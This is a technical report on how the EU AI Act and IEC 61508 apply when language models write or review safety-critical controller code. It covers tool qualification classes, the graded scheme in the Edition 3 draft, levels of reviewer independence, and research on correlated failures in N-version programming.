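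The 2024 text applies these rules for products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of a wider package of changes to the Act. A company that plans to sell a learned safety component should therefore work from the Act as amended, not from the dates or the list in the 2024 text.

The date makes no difference for a conventional component written by AI, because the rules apply only to AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The interlock program follows a fixed instruction to cut the power when the cover rises by 5 mm, so it does not infer anything.

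The interlock program is not an AI system under the Act merely because a language model wrote its rules. Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Read literally, this exclusion does not cover the program, but a system outside the exclusion must still meet the definition. The recital also describes the ability to derive models or algorithms from data as part of what it means to infer, and the program lacks this ability even though the language model has it.

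The language model is clearly an AI system or part of one. But the finished blade machine does not contain it, so using it in design does not make it a safety component of that machine. The Act has separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, including technical documentation. Meeting these duties could give a machine builder some information about the model in general, but no evidence that it wrote this particular interlock correctly.

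Neither regulation specifically requires disclosure that a model wrote a conventional safety program. A notified body could therefore examine such a program without knowing its origin, unless the manufacturer's records show it. An assessor working to IEC 61508 has more reason to ask, because the standard also sets requirements for development tools.

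## Qualifying an AI model as a design tool

Hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces from a controller program, so a fault in the compiler could leave the reactor's shutdown valve open even if the source code is correct. IEC 61508 therefore has rules for off-line support tools, software that developers use but that does not run in the finished system. The language model that wrote the shutdown program also fits this description. Tool qualification is the evidence that developers can trust a tool for a given use, and a company might hope that code from a qualified model would need less checking.

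### Three classes of tool

Edition 2 of IEC 61508 sorts tools by the harm their errors can do. The definitions and conventional examples below come from the 61508 Association's assessors' guide (2023). The AI uses in the last column are invented.

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Conventional examples | AI model in a similar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | It cannot affect the executable code, even indirectly | Text editor, configuration control tool | A model corrects the spelling in the minutes of a meeting |
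| T2 | It can hide a defect but cannot create one | Static analyser, test coverage tool | A model writes tests for the shutdown program |
| T3 | It can put a defect into the executable code | Optimising compiler | A model writes the shutdown program |

The class depends on how the project uses the tool, so one model can belong to all three classes. The 61508 Association regards a source code generator as more critical than a text editor but less critical than a compiler. It gives no reason, but one may be that people can read generated source code before they compile it.

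A model that drafts safety requirements is hard to classify as T1 or T3. IEC's examples of T1 include requirements tools that do not generate code, and that class suits a database that stores what engineers type. But if a model drafts a requirement to ignore sudden changes in pressure, and programmers implement it as a dangerous filter, the model has contributed indirectly to the program, and the definition of T3 covers indirect contributions. The choice matters because developers need neither qualify a T1 tool nor analyse its risks, even if its errors could affect safety, as EL-Sayed (2024) points out in *IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification*, a presentation for the testing and certification company UL Solutions. A cautious assessor would go by the definition and treat the model as T3.

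### What a T3 tool needs

Clause 7.4.4 of Part 3 requires developers to justify their choice of tools. T2 and T3 tools also need a specification or manual that defines what they do and how people may use them. Developers must assess how much the project relies on each of these tools and how the tool could fail. According to the 61508 Association, suitable measures against failure include working around known bugs, using only some of the tool's functions, checking its output, and using a second, different tool for the same job.

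For T3 tools, IEC 61508 also requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification. A record of successful use in similar projects can provide part of this evidence, and tests can provide the rest. The test record should include the tool's version, the functions tested, the test cases and every failure. The test cases should resemble the project's own work. For example, a team whose program uses many pointers should test the compiler on code that does too.

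Such evidence is hard to produce for a language model because no specification defines its correct output. A tester can tell when a C compiler is wrong because the C standard defines what the compiled program must do for given source code. No standard does this for a request such as "close the valve at 12 bar", which leaves open whether the pressure is absolute or gauge. A provider's manual can describe how to send a request and how long the answer may be, but a model could conform to that manual and still write a dangerous program.

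Developers must also qualify every new version of a tool. Evidence from the old version can count if the new one is unlikely to contain new faults, but the 61508 Association warns that developers cannot assume this of complex tools such as compilers. It suggests rebuilding an earlier release of the application with the new compiler and comparing the test results. The comparison works because both compilers start from the same source code and should produce programs that behave the same way. A new language model would probably write a different program in response to the old request. If that program passed the old tests, this would be weak evidence of how well the model would answer the next request.

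EL-Sayed criticises IEC 61508 because its qualification requirements for T2 and T3 tools are not proportional to the SIL. The 61508 Association's checklist supports this criticism, since nearly all of it applies equally to a SIL 1 machine guard and a SIL 3 shutdown. The criticism is slightly overstated, though, because Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* notes that a table in Part 3 lists techniques for tools and programming languages by target SIL. EL-Sayed also writes that IEC 61508 does not require a risk assessment of tools, but the Association expects developers to assess how every T2 and T3 tool could fail.

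Tool vendors complain instead that the rules are vague. Siemens finds that they leave more room for interpretation than the rules for cars. LDRA's *Tool qualification for IEC 61508 and its derivatives* suggests borrowing procedures from the car and aviation standards for more demanding applications. Both companies sell tools and help with qualification, so they have a commercial interest in presenting it as difficult, but the vagueness is a real problem for a team that has an AI model to qualify and no precedent to follow.

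### The graded scheme in Edition 3

IEC has written a new Annex H to Part 3 for Edition 3. The annex is normative in the 2025 draft, so its rules are binding. Gofore expects the more explicit rules to reduce the work of selecting tools on each project. EL-Sayed shows how the scheme works.

The developer first determines the tool's impact class. Class 3 covers tools that automatically transform or generate something and can introduce errors into a safety function. Class 2 covers tools that look for errors and may miss them. Class 1 covers tools whose errors have a negligible impact compared with human errors, and these need no qualification.

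The next input is the tool's functional safety impact, rated from 1 to 4. The heading of EL-Sayed's table uses "SIL" instead, so the impact for the reactor's SIL 2 shutdown is presumably 2. The developer then rates how well the project can detect the tool's errors. The rating is TD1 if the project detects them on the tool's own input or output, TD2 if it detects them on data derived from that input or output, and TD3 if it does neither.

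From these three inputs the developer reads off a minimum grade of confidence in the tool, called TUS (tool usage for safety), from 1 to 4. For class 3 tools, the grades are:

| Functional safety impact | TD1: errors caught on the tool's own input or output | TD2: errors caught on derived data | TD3: no such detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
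| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

These values come from a draft that EL-Sayed presented in November 2024. The February 2025 draft also contains tables for the detection levels, the minimum grades and the evidence. Values may have changed since 2024, so a project should use those in the published edition.

A code-writing model belongs in class 3. A supplier could not justify class 1 by showing that the model makes no more mistakes than a programmer, because class 1 requires the tool's errors to be negligible compared with human ones. The best system that Chen and colleagues tested still got 12 percent of its controller programs wrong.

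If the shutdown had to meet SIL 3, the model would need only grade 1 if reviewers catch its errors by reading the generated code. It would need grade 2 if the team catches them only in something derived from the code, such as the compiled program under test, and grade 3 without either kind of detection. For the actual SIL 2 shutdown, the corresponding requirements are no minimum grade, grade 1 and grade 2. A model that only writes tests is in class 2 and needs either the same grade or one lower.

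Annex H would therefore meet the complaint about proportionality. Its result also depends heavily on the detection level, which is easier to claim than to justify. TD1 requires the project to detect the errors the tool can introduce, so a signed review form is not enough. The vendor of a conventional tool can list its typical errors, and the team can check for each one. A language model can introduce almost any program error, including a noise filter that looks plausible but is wrong, so a TD1 claim depends on how often reviewers catch such errors.

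### Direct and indirect verification

IEC's draft of Part 4 defines two ways to verify a tool's output. Direct verification does not depend on any other software tool. Indirect verification depends on at least one other tool, or takes place after developers integrate the output with other elements of the system.

An engineer can verify the shutdown program directly by reading it against its specification, or indirectly by compiling it and feeding it pressure curves on the controller. The indirect result also depends on the compiler and the test equipment, so test equipment that supplies the wrong pressures could hide the model's mistake. Indirect checks are still necessary, since a reader can easily miss a command that goes out one scan late.

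The definitions do not quite match the detection levels. A static analyser examines the generated code itself, which suggests TD1, but it is another software tool, so the verification is indirect. If the published text reserves TD1 for direct verification, a team relying on an analyser at level 3 would need a grade 2 model instead of a grade 1 model. The team could avoid this by also having people read the code.

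The analyser is also a T2 tool. Qt's *Axivion for AI powered workflows* advertises that its analyser's core contains no AI, which keeps the analyser qualifiable under IEC 61508, and that it applies the same rules to code from people and from models. If a company used a language model to review generated code instead, both the code generator and the reviewer would be tools with no specification.

For Edition 3, IEC has added a reference to software support tools to Part 2, which covers hardware. An engineer can verify generated Verilog directly by reading it. The network of gates that a synthesis tool makes from the Verilog is derived data, so a circuit team that checks only the gates would start from TD2.

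### What the provider of a hosted model can supply

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over a network. The table below shows the evidence EL-Sayed lists for each grade and an estimate of what is available for a hosted model. HR means highly recommended and R means recommended. EL-Sayed does not explain PR, which appears where one would expect a weaker recommendation than R.

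| Evidence | TUS 1 | TUS 2 | TUS 3 | TUS 4 | For a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage plan and classification | HR | HR | HR | HR | The user can write it |
| User documentation | HR | HR | HR | HR | The provider can describe the service, but not what code to expect |
| Integration and assessment in the user's setting | R | HR | HR | HR | The user can test one version |
| Configuration management | R | HR | HR | HR | The user can record the version, settings and instructions |
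| Tool specification, and verification against it | PR | R | HR | HR | Nobody has a specification of correct output |
| Architecture, module design, and module tests with coverage | PR | R | R | HR | Available for the surrounding software, but hardly meaningful for the trained model |
| Usage history | R | HR | R | R | It largely starts again with each version |
| Problem management | R | HR | HR | HR | The provider can report tendencies, but seldom exact conditions |

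A company could assemble most of the evidence for grade 1 by itself. Grade 2 would be harder but perhaps possible, since a good usage history is highly recommended but a tool specification is only recommended. From grade 3, the specification is also highly recommended, and a long usage history is not an obvious substitute for it. A hosted model is therefore unlikely to qualify for level 3 work at present unless the project has another way to detect its errors.

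Frequent updates make even a usage history hard to establish. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) warns that each new version of a tool needs lengthy and expensive requalification. If the provider alters the model without changing its name, the user may not know that the history has started again. Suppliers of conventional safety tools try to prevent this. IAR, for example, sells certified compilers and offers to lock them into containers (self-contained software packages) so that customers can freeze a version and reproduce a build.

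Running the model locally would let a user keep one version for years, but it would not supply the missing specification. SmartFactoryOWL's *GeneriST* describes an assistant for Mitsubishi Electric controllers that generates code on the company's own premises. The developers wanted to protect confidential data and to handle the manufacturer's own dialect.

A frozen model can still give different answers to the same request. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a control program ten times from the same specification. One version did not compile. Of the other nine, seven failed first in one verification tool, one failed in a second tool, and one failed while being translated for checking. A single successful test is therefore little evidence about the next answer. The user would have to repeat each test many times to estimate how often the model goes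 wrong.

Such an estimate would be useful but would not remove the need for review. A compiler fault tends to recur under the same conditions, so tests on one program are evidence about others. But if tests show that a model gets one controller program in eight wrong, the user still does not know whether the shutdown program is correct.

For the same reason, a list of a model's known problems is of limited use. A compiler's list might include a setting that removes a safety check from certain loops, and developers can avoid that setting. The fault table from Chen and colleagues is the nearest equivalent for models. Reviewers can use it as a reminder to check limits and resets, but developers have no setting to avoid.

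Version control is the easiest item. The 61508 Association expects developers to be able to reconstruct every recorded version of the system. They can do this by storing the generated source code and building from it, but not by asking a non-deterministic model to write the program again. The compiler has to remain available because every build depends on it, but the model is no longer needed once it has written the program.

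### Conventional code generators

Many engineers already use conventional code generators, which translate a diagram of the controller's behaviour into C. MISRA (2025), which publishes the MISRA coding rules, compares this to compilation. The diagram has a defined meaning and engineers can run it as a simulation, so a tester can check whether the C program behaves the same way. The 61508 Association asks for a documented assessment of the generator, using test diagrams at least as large and varied as those in the real project.

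MISRA relaxes some of its rules for code from these generators. According to Parasoft, a vendor of testing tools, MISRA holds code from language models to the same rules as handwritten code, because models lack the deterministic guarantees of conventional generators. Parasoft adds that such code must undergo static analysis, peer review and unit testing. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* describes autogenerated code as code that no human ever reads or modifies. A company that wants to leave generated code unread therefore needs a generator it can trust, and language models do not yet qualify.

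*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* proposes trusting the checking tools instead of the model. Claude Opus 4.8 writes Java that developers can read, and other software extracts formal descriptions from it for three verification tools to check. In 30 first attempts at three control programs, including one for a chemical detector, no program passed every check. When the model received the tools' findings, all 15 runs passed after two or three attempts. In 15 more runs, the model received only compiler and translation errors, and every final program failed at least one of the three tools' checks.

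This arrangement lets a project rely on checks instead of qualifying the model to a high grade. It seems to fit TD2, which would mean grade 2 at level 3, because the three tools check descriptions derived from the Java. But the project then has to trust the extraction software and the verification tools. An early version of the extraction software produced conditions that were true of any program, so a tool could pass the code without proving anything. The researchers added a check for such empty passes and describe qualifying the whole chain as substantial future work.

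### Tool rules for cars and aircraft

Standards in other sectors also require developers to classify a tool and then qualify it, although LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* notes that the details differ. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, assigns one of three tool confidence levels based on the tool's impact and the chance of detecting its errors. Annex H uses similar inputs but includes the safety level in the same table. EL-Sayed lists four ways to qualify a tool under ISO 26262: a history of use, tests of the tool, an evaluation of how the vendor developed it, and development to a safety standard.

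*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) discusses ISO 26262 together with DO-330, the aviation standard for tools. The tool's user is fully responsible for qualifying it, and the qualification applies only to a specific application. Suppliers can help with a qualification kit containing, for example, the tool's requirements, a list of its error messages, descriptions of its data flow and control flow, and test reports. A model provider could supply test reports, but an assessor would learn almost nothing about why the model produced a particular pressure limit from a description of the data flow through billions of parameters.

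Even if a provider obtained a certificate for use in cars, it would therefore not be enough to qualify the model for the reactor. But the 2021 paper also mentions an alternative to qualifying a tool, which is to verify everything it produces by hand.

### Tool or author

A company that has people verify everything a model writes is in effect treating the model as an author. Nobody qualifies a human programmer as a tool, or expects a programmer to write the same program twice. The company relies on the programmer's competence and has other people check the work. The 61508 Association treats code review as mandatory at every SIL, so a team that follows IEC 61508 already has to do much of this checking.

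An assistant at the automotive company AUMOVIO, described in *Generation and Verification* (2026), fits this approach. Its designers built it around the usual conditions for accepting safety-critical code, which are review, a link to a requirement and checks before a developer commits the code. In a pilot on real C and C++ projects, developers used the verification function more than any other, including on their own existing code. They did not fully trust the generated code despite its scores, which is the right attitude for a reviewer. They also preferred the faster configuration, so a company cannot assume people will wait for the most thorough check.

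IEC wrote the competence rules for people, which makes it difficult to treat a model as an author. The 61508 Association expects the developers who implement the safety requirements to review them first, understand the notation and agree with the assigned level. The people named on that review should be the ones who design and write the code. A model can list objections to a requirement, and some may be good, but it has no training record or professional experience for an assessor to examine.

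A person therefore has to take the author's role. One engineer should study the generated program until they understand it as well as if they had written it, and a second engineer should review it. If the same engineer writes the instructions, reads the program and approves it, only one person has read a program that would once have had both an author and a reviewer. The second reading uses up some of the time the model saved, but it seems worthwhile at SIL 2 and above.

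The tool rules still apply if the company calls the model an author, because the definition of a support tool does not depend on who reads the output. The company should record the model as a T3 tool, state that it does not rely on the model's correctness, and name full review as the measure against the model's errors. With TD1, the draft table then sets no minimum grade for the reactor's shutdown and a minimum of grade 1 at levels 3 and 4. The two approaches therefore require much the same work, provided the reviewers catch the errors.

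Neither approach helps if nobody can read what the model produces. An engineer can study a 200-line interlock program, but not a network of a million logic gates that a model has generated without Verilog. The company would have to rely on checks with other tools. At level 4, even good checks on derived data would leave it needing a grade 3 model, which requires a specification that no provider can yet write.

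## Who may check a design: levels of independence

A company that relies on reviewers instead of qualifying the model as a tool has to decide who the reviewers may be. The author's colleague, the quality department or an outside firm could examine the reactor's shutdown program. IEC 61508 classifies reviewers by how independent they are of the work, and for functional safety assessment it requires more independence at higher SILs.

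### Person, department and organisation

Part 4 of the standard defines three levels of independence. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the work. An independent organisation shares no management or other resources with the organisations responsible for the work.

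These levels do not always follow company boundaries. In a draft of Part 1, IEC (1997) notes that a large company may have an internal body separate enough to count as an independent organisation. A small company may have to go outside even for an independent person, for example if all four of its engineers worked on the shutdown and so cannot assess it.

The table below puts Edition 2's minimum levels for assessment into words, following Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a web page from the automation supplier.

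| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Sufficient | Sufficient for easier projects | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Independent department | More than the minimum | Appropriate for harder projects | Sufficient for easier projects | Insufficient |
| Independent organisation | More than the minimum | More than the minimum | Appropriate for harder projects | Required |

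If a system carries out several safety functions, the one with the highest SIL determines how independent the assessor must be. If a SIL 3 function were added to the reactor's controller, an independent person would therefore no longer be sufficient as assessor of the system.

These levels apply while engineers design and build the safety-related system. For the other lifecycle phases, such as hazard analysis and operation, the 1997 draft has a second table with the same pattern. Its four columns are for minor injury, one death, several deaths and very many deaths. If a burst reactor could kill several people, the assessor of the hazard analysis must come from at least an independent department, although an independent person may be enough for the SIL 2 program. The stricter requirement is reasonable because the shutdown needs only SIL 2 on account of the credit the hazard analysis gave the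 relief valve, and even a perfect program would not make up for an error in that credit.

### When the stricter option applies

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the project has to choose between two levels of independence. IEC's 1997 draft lists five factors that favour the stricter one: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a novel design, novel technology, and a lack of standardised design features. Once the stricter level applies, the draft classes the lower one as not recommended. This is firmer than Yokogawa's description of the stricter level as preferable, which makes it sound optional. If no sector standard determines the level, the project should record the reason for its choice.

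These factors may not cover a program that is novel only because a model wrote it. Suppose the supplier has programmed twenty similar shutdowns by hand. The new one has the same design, runs on the same make of controller and is no more complex, so on a literal reading an independent person could assess it.

In the same draft's annex on competence, IEC advises stricter requirements for people's competence if the design, the "design procedures" or the application are new. This phrase fits better, because having a model write the code is a new design procedure. Under this wording, the supplier needs a more competent assessor but not necessarily a more independent one.

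The supplier should still choose an independent department. The factors favour greater independence where past experience is a poor guide to what may go wrong, which applies to a new source of mistakes as well as a new kind of machine.

### Verification in Edition 2

The graded tables in Edition 2 cover assessment, but most design mistakes should be found earlier, during verification. Nunns, an engineer at the automation company ABB, writes that the project team itself typically plans and carries out verification, validation and audits.

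The 1997 draft covers independence in verification only in a note. Under that note, the degree of independence depends on factors such as the size of the project and the novelty of the design, and sector standards may specify it. The CASS checklist for Edition 2 adds a narrower rule that suitable peers must have reviewed the software safety requirements if the software developer also wrote them. If a model drafted the requirements for the reactor project and then wrote the code, applying the rule in spirit would mean that people who did not prepare the draft must review the requirements before anyone relies on them.

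An assessor cannot make up for weak verification by reading everything again. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) describes assessment as a judgement that draws on the records of verification, validation and audits. The assessor also asks whether the requirements are complete and sufficient, but under CASS, assessors check only a representative sample of the software requirements. If a model was the program's only reviewer before assessment, an outside assessor could find a complete set of review records and never look at the noise filter.

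Some products may not get this later check. The 61508 Association noted in 2019 that two machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, did not explicitly require a functional safety assessment. A maker of blade machines that followed them still had to show that someone had monitored and reviewed the work in an equivalent way.

### What Edition 3 adds

The 2025 draft of Part 1 extends graded independence beyond assessment. A new Annex B sets binding minimum levels of independence in three tables, one for verification, one for validation, and one for audit and assessment together. The draft of Part 4 contains new definitions of these levels. IEC's list of changes for the final text still includes the annex.

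For AI-written code, the minimum independence that Edition 3 sets for verification matters more than the clause on AI in the scope of Part 1. Under Edition 2, a supplier could argue that a second run of the same model was an adequate review of the shutdown program, since no table set a minimum for verification. Under Edition 3, the supplier will have to name a reviewer at the level in the table. The levels may differ between the three activities, so a project should take each level from the published edition and not reuse the old assessment table for all of them.

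Annex B is only two pages long in the draft, which leaves little room for rules on AI. Unless the new definitions cover software that reviews other software, projects will have to decide for themselves what independence means when both the designers and the checkers use an AI model.

### Pressure and blindness

Independence protects against pressure to approve a design and against blindness to one's own mistakes. A reviewer whose manager has promised delivery on Friday has a reason to let a doubtful line pass. An engineer who believes that the pressure in a vessel never jumps will see nothing wrong with a noise filter they wrote to discard jumps, even with a month to review it.

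James Lynskey, a consultant at the certification company Intertek, writes in *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) that a higher SIL calls for stronger protection against "self-confirmation bias" as well as against technical error. He adds that many organisations notice late in a project that their assessors already work inside the delivery team and that the reporting lines are fixed.

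The three levels reflect an assessor's distance from the author's management much better than they reflect differences in thinking. An independent person may report to the author's manager. A separate department has its own head, though that head and the author's may answer to the same director. An outside organisation has its own management, though it may want the client's next contract. Each level makes it easier for the assessor to refuse to approve the design. But most of the protection against overlooked errors comes at the first level, when someone other than the author reads the work. An outside assessor who trained at the same university and uses the same textbook as the author may miss the same errors.

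Organisational distance was a tolerable proxy for different ways of reading the code when reviewers were human, because two people who work in different places usually differ in experience too. But two companies can now use the same language model, in which case the proxy fails.

Using a model as a reviewer also changes how pressure can affect the review. The model has no salary or promotion to lose, but the person who runs it may. A project manager who dislikes an engineer's refusal to approve a design has to argue with the engineer or find another one, and colleagues will notice. If a model rejects the design, the manager can reword the request and run it again until it approves. A team that uses a model as a reviewer should therefore settle the instructions in advance and keep the result of every run.

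### Five arrangements

The definitions cover only people and the bodies they work for, so a model cannot be an independent person, even if it had no part in the design. Whether a project satisfies the wording depends on who uses the model and who makes the judgement. The table applies the Edition 2 rules to five arrangements for the shutdown program.

| Arrangement | Does it satisfy the wording? | Does it serve the purpose? |
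|---|---|---|
| The same model writes and reviews the program | Not for assessment; arguably for verification | Hardly |
| Two models from one company write and review it | Not for assessment; arguably for verification | Unproven |
| Two separate companies write and assess it with products that run on one base model | Yes, at any SIL | Against pressure, but not against blindness |
| An independent engineer assesses it with help from the model that wrote it | Yes at SIL 1, and sometimes at SIL 2 | Only if the engineer reaches a view without the model |
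| A certification body uses that model too | Yes, at any SIL | Against pressure, but against blindness only where its people judge for themselves |

A model that reviews its own program in a new conversation has no record of how it wrote the program, but it still has the same parameters. If those parameters led it to read 12 bar as gauge pressure when it wrote the code, they may well lead it to accept that reading in review. The faulty gripper program passed its formal check in much the same way.

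A review by the same model still has some use because the model's output varies from run to run, so a second run may catch a slip that the first one made by chance. Models can also apply explicit rules strictly, as the AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments did. But the noise filter breaks no rule that the reviewer could cite. Developers can use such a review to clean up the code before verification starts, but should not count it as verification.

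A supplier might generate the program with a provider's large model and review it with a smaller one from the same provider. The models have different parameters, which is better than using one model for both tasks, but the provider may have trained both on much of the same data and by similar methods. Engineers meet the same problem with two valves of different sizes from one factory. They would look for shared materials and failures rather than assume independence from the part numbers. Nobody should count the second model as a separate reviewer without measurements of how often the two make the same mistake.

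If people in two departments run the two models, the arrangement meets the wording to the extent that those people are independent. The provider's structure is irrelevant to the definitions because the provider is not responsible for any phase of the reactor project.

Suppose a supplier writes a program with one vendor's coding assistant, and an outside assessor examines it with another vendor's review product. Both vendors built their products on the same base model. The supplier and the assessor have separate managers, staff and accounts, so they appear to meet even the SIL 4 requirement for an independent organisation.

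One could object that IEC 61508 requires separation in "other resources" as well as management, and that a shared model is a shared resource. Probably no one had this in mind in 1997. A very broad reading would also forbid the two firms to own the same compiler or the same copy of the standard, so the objection works better if it covers only resources that contribute to the judgement. A compiler translates the program for both firms, but a model that outputs "no dangerous faults found" performs part of the assessment.

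A harder problem is that the supplier and the assessor may use the same base model without knowing it. Product names often don't identify the base model, and a vendor can replace it in an update. The 1997 draft already requires the verification plan to document the tools, so the supplier could record the base model and version there. The assessment plan has to list the resources it needs, so the assessor could record the same details in that plan. Anyone comparing the two plans would then see any overlap.

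**An engineer and the author model.** The order of work matters most in this pairing. Suppose the engineer starts by asking the model to explain the program. The model answers, correctly, that the filter suppresses electrical noise. The engineer then checks only whether the code does this, finds that it does, and moves on.

An engineer who starts from the hazard analysis would list the ways pressure can rise and trace each one through the code. Tracing the fastest rise would lead them to the filter. After writing down their own findings, the engineer can ask the model for more, with little risk that its account will replace theirs. The 61508 Association advises that assessors need to know the field well enough to notice what is missing, since the most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas that nobody addressed. A summary of the code is unlikely to reveal those omissions.

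An independent certification body assesses products for many manufacturers. If it judged designs using the same AI model that generated them, it could miss the same fault in all of them. The fault could then spread across an industry, whereas a supplier's careless review affects that supplier's customers.

Under a useful rule in the 1997 draft, tools used in design or assessment should themselves be subject to the functional safety assessment, to a degree that depends on their effect on safety. A certification body could reasonably let a model check that every document has a revision number, because a person can easily verify the answer. If the body instead uses the model to determine whether the test cases cover every dangerous rise in pressure, it needs evidence that the model can do this, which raises the same problems as qualifying the model for the supplier. The body would also be assessing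 its own tool, so someone else should examine that evidence.

### What an assessor needs to see

Under the 1997 draft, assessors must have access to everyone involved in the lifecycle and to all relevant information. Assessors cannot interview a model, so the supplier should keep the instructions given to the model, the outputs that were rejected and the changes people made afterwards. Assessors can use these records to see whether the engineers questioned the code or accepted the first version that ran.

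Details of how a component was designed are easiest to obtain from its manufacturer. The 61508 Association (2023) favours a separate assessment of each element, such as a safety controller, in which the assessor can see confidential design information and process details. A plant builder who buys the finished controller usually gets a certificate and a safety manual. If the controller's assessor never asks whether an AI model wrote the firmware, the plant builder has little chance of finding out.

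The timing of assessments also matters. The Association's 2019 guide describes assessments after the requirements, after the design and before the hazard is present, with further ones during operation and after modifications. The Association complains that plant operators often plan only the one just before start-up. An assessor who approves the requirements before the model writes any code knows that they came first, but one who arrives just before start-up has to work this out from version records.

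### Who signs

The IEC requires the project to appoint "one or more persons" to carry out the assessment, and they must recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. A model can draft the report, but the people appointed remain answerable for the judgements in it. The 61508 Association expects whoever has overall accountability to be an expert who can think beyond the usual rules instead of just following a checklist. An assessor should sign the report only if they can defend its conclusion without asking the model again.

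The signature does not transfer the plant owner's responsibility either. According to Yokogawa, the end user may delegate any phase of the lifecycle but always keeps final responsibility for it. The reactor's owner therefore has good reason to ask which models the assessor used and what the assessor checked without them, although Edition 2 does not specifically require this.

Certification companies could make this easier by publishing rules on which judgements they reserve for people. Intertek's article explains at length why assessors need distance from the developers, but it does not mention AI. Fraunhofer and the drafters of ISO/IEC TS 22440 are already preparing for AI in checking. Until certification companies publish such rules, a client can put the requirement in the contract. The contract could require the assessor to disclose every model used, keep the records of each run, and have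 a named person examine the hazard analysis and the code before seeing any model's assessment of them.

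## How often designers and checkers make the same mistake

A second reviewer adds little if they miss the same faults as the first. IEC 61508 grades reviewers' independence by how separate their management is, which does not show how often they make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this overlap for separately written programs since the 1980s, and more recently for language models.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

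In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method works best if different versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, first presenting the experiment in 1985 and describing it in full in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program receives radar points, checks conditions such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

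Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

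One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. Some students checked whether the angle between the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Similar training does not seem to explain the shared faults, since those found in a preliminary analysis all occurred in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other participants.

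Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had followed no rigorous process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In their own six-version experiment, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

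In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that programs can fail together because of different faults, so a count of identical faults does not test independence. Their programs were also more reliable than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. The 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which gave programmers less freedom to differ. They added that a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had tested 20 programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

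The reply is convincing on independence, but it doesn't settle whether a stricter process would produce fewer shared faults. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later co-wrote a paper that still described fault correlation as debatable (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*).

Knight and Leveson's counts show that a second version can help a great deal, and they did not conclude that it is useless. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. That is far more than the 0.4 expected if failures were independent, but still about fifty times fewer than for one program.

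### Why separate authors fail together

In 1985 David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee published a model of why programs fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine every program that a given development method might produce. For an input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen one of these programs fails on x. If two programs are chosen separately, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in service gives:

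P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average over inputs, and the second step uses the definition of variance. E[θ]² is the probability of a joint failure if the programs failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it adds to that probability. Programs written in complete isolation can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

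Suppose that half of the shutdown programs a model might write for the reactor contain the dangerous noise filter and fail only on the fastest 2 percent of pressure rises. So θ is 0.5 on 2 percent of demands and 0 on the rest:

- The average failure probability is 0.02 × 0.5 = 10⁻².
- Independence predicts a joint failure probability of (10⁻²)² = 10⁻⁴.
- The true value is 0.02 × 0.5² = 5 × 10⁻³.

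The second program only halves the probability of failure. Given the reactor's hardware, the software can fail on at most about 1 demand in 700, or 1.4 × 10⁻³. The pair would easily meet this limit if the two programs failed independently, but its actual failure probability is more than three times the limit.

The value of 5 × 10⁻³ is an average over all possible pairs. In a quarter of pairs, both programs contain the filter and miss every fast rise. In the rest, the two programs never fail together. The owner has bought one pair and does not know which kind it is.

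### Pairing a person with a model

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two programs written by different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, but it can also be negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Two programs can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

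A program written by an engineer and one written by a model might seem an ideal pair. Suppose the engineer is good at physics and the model is good at details of controller logic:

| Kind of demand | Share of demands | Chance that a model's program fails | Chance that an engineer's program fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast pressure rise | 2% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Pressure rise during a reset | 2% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
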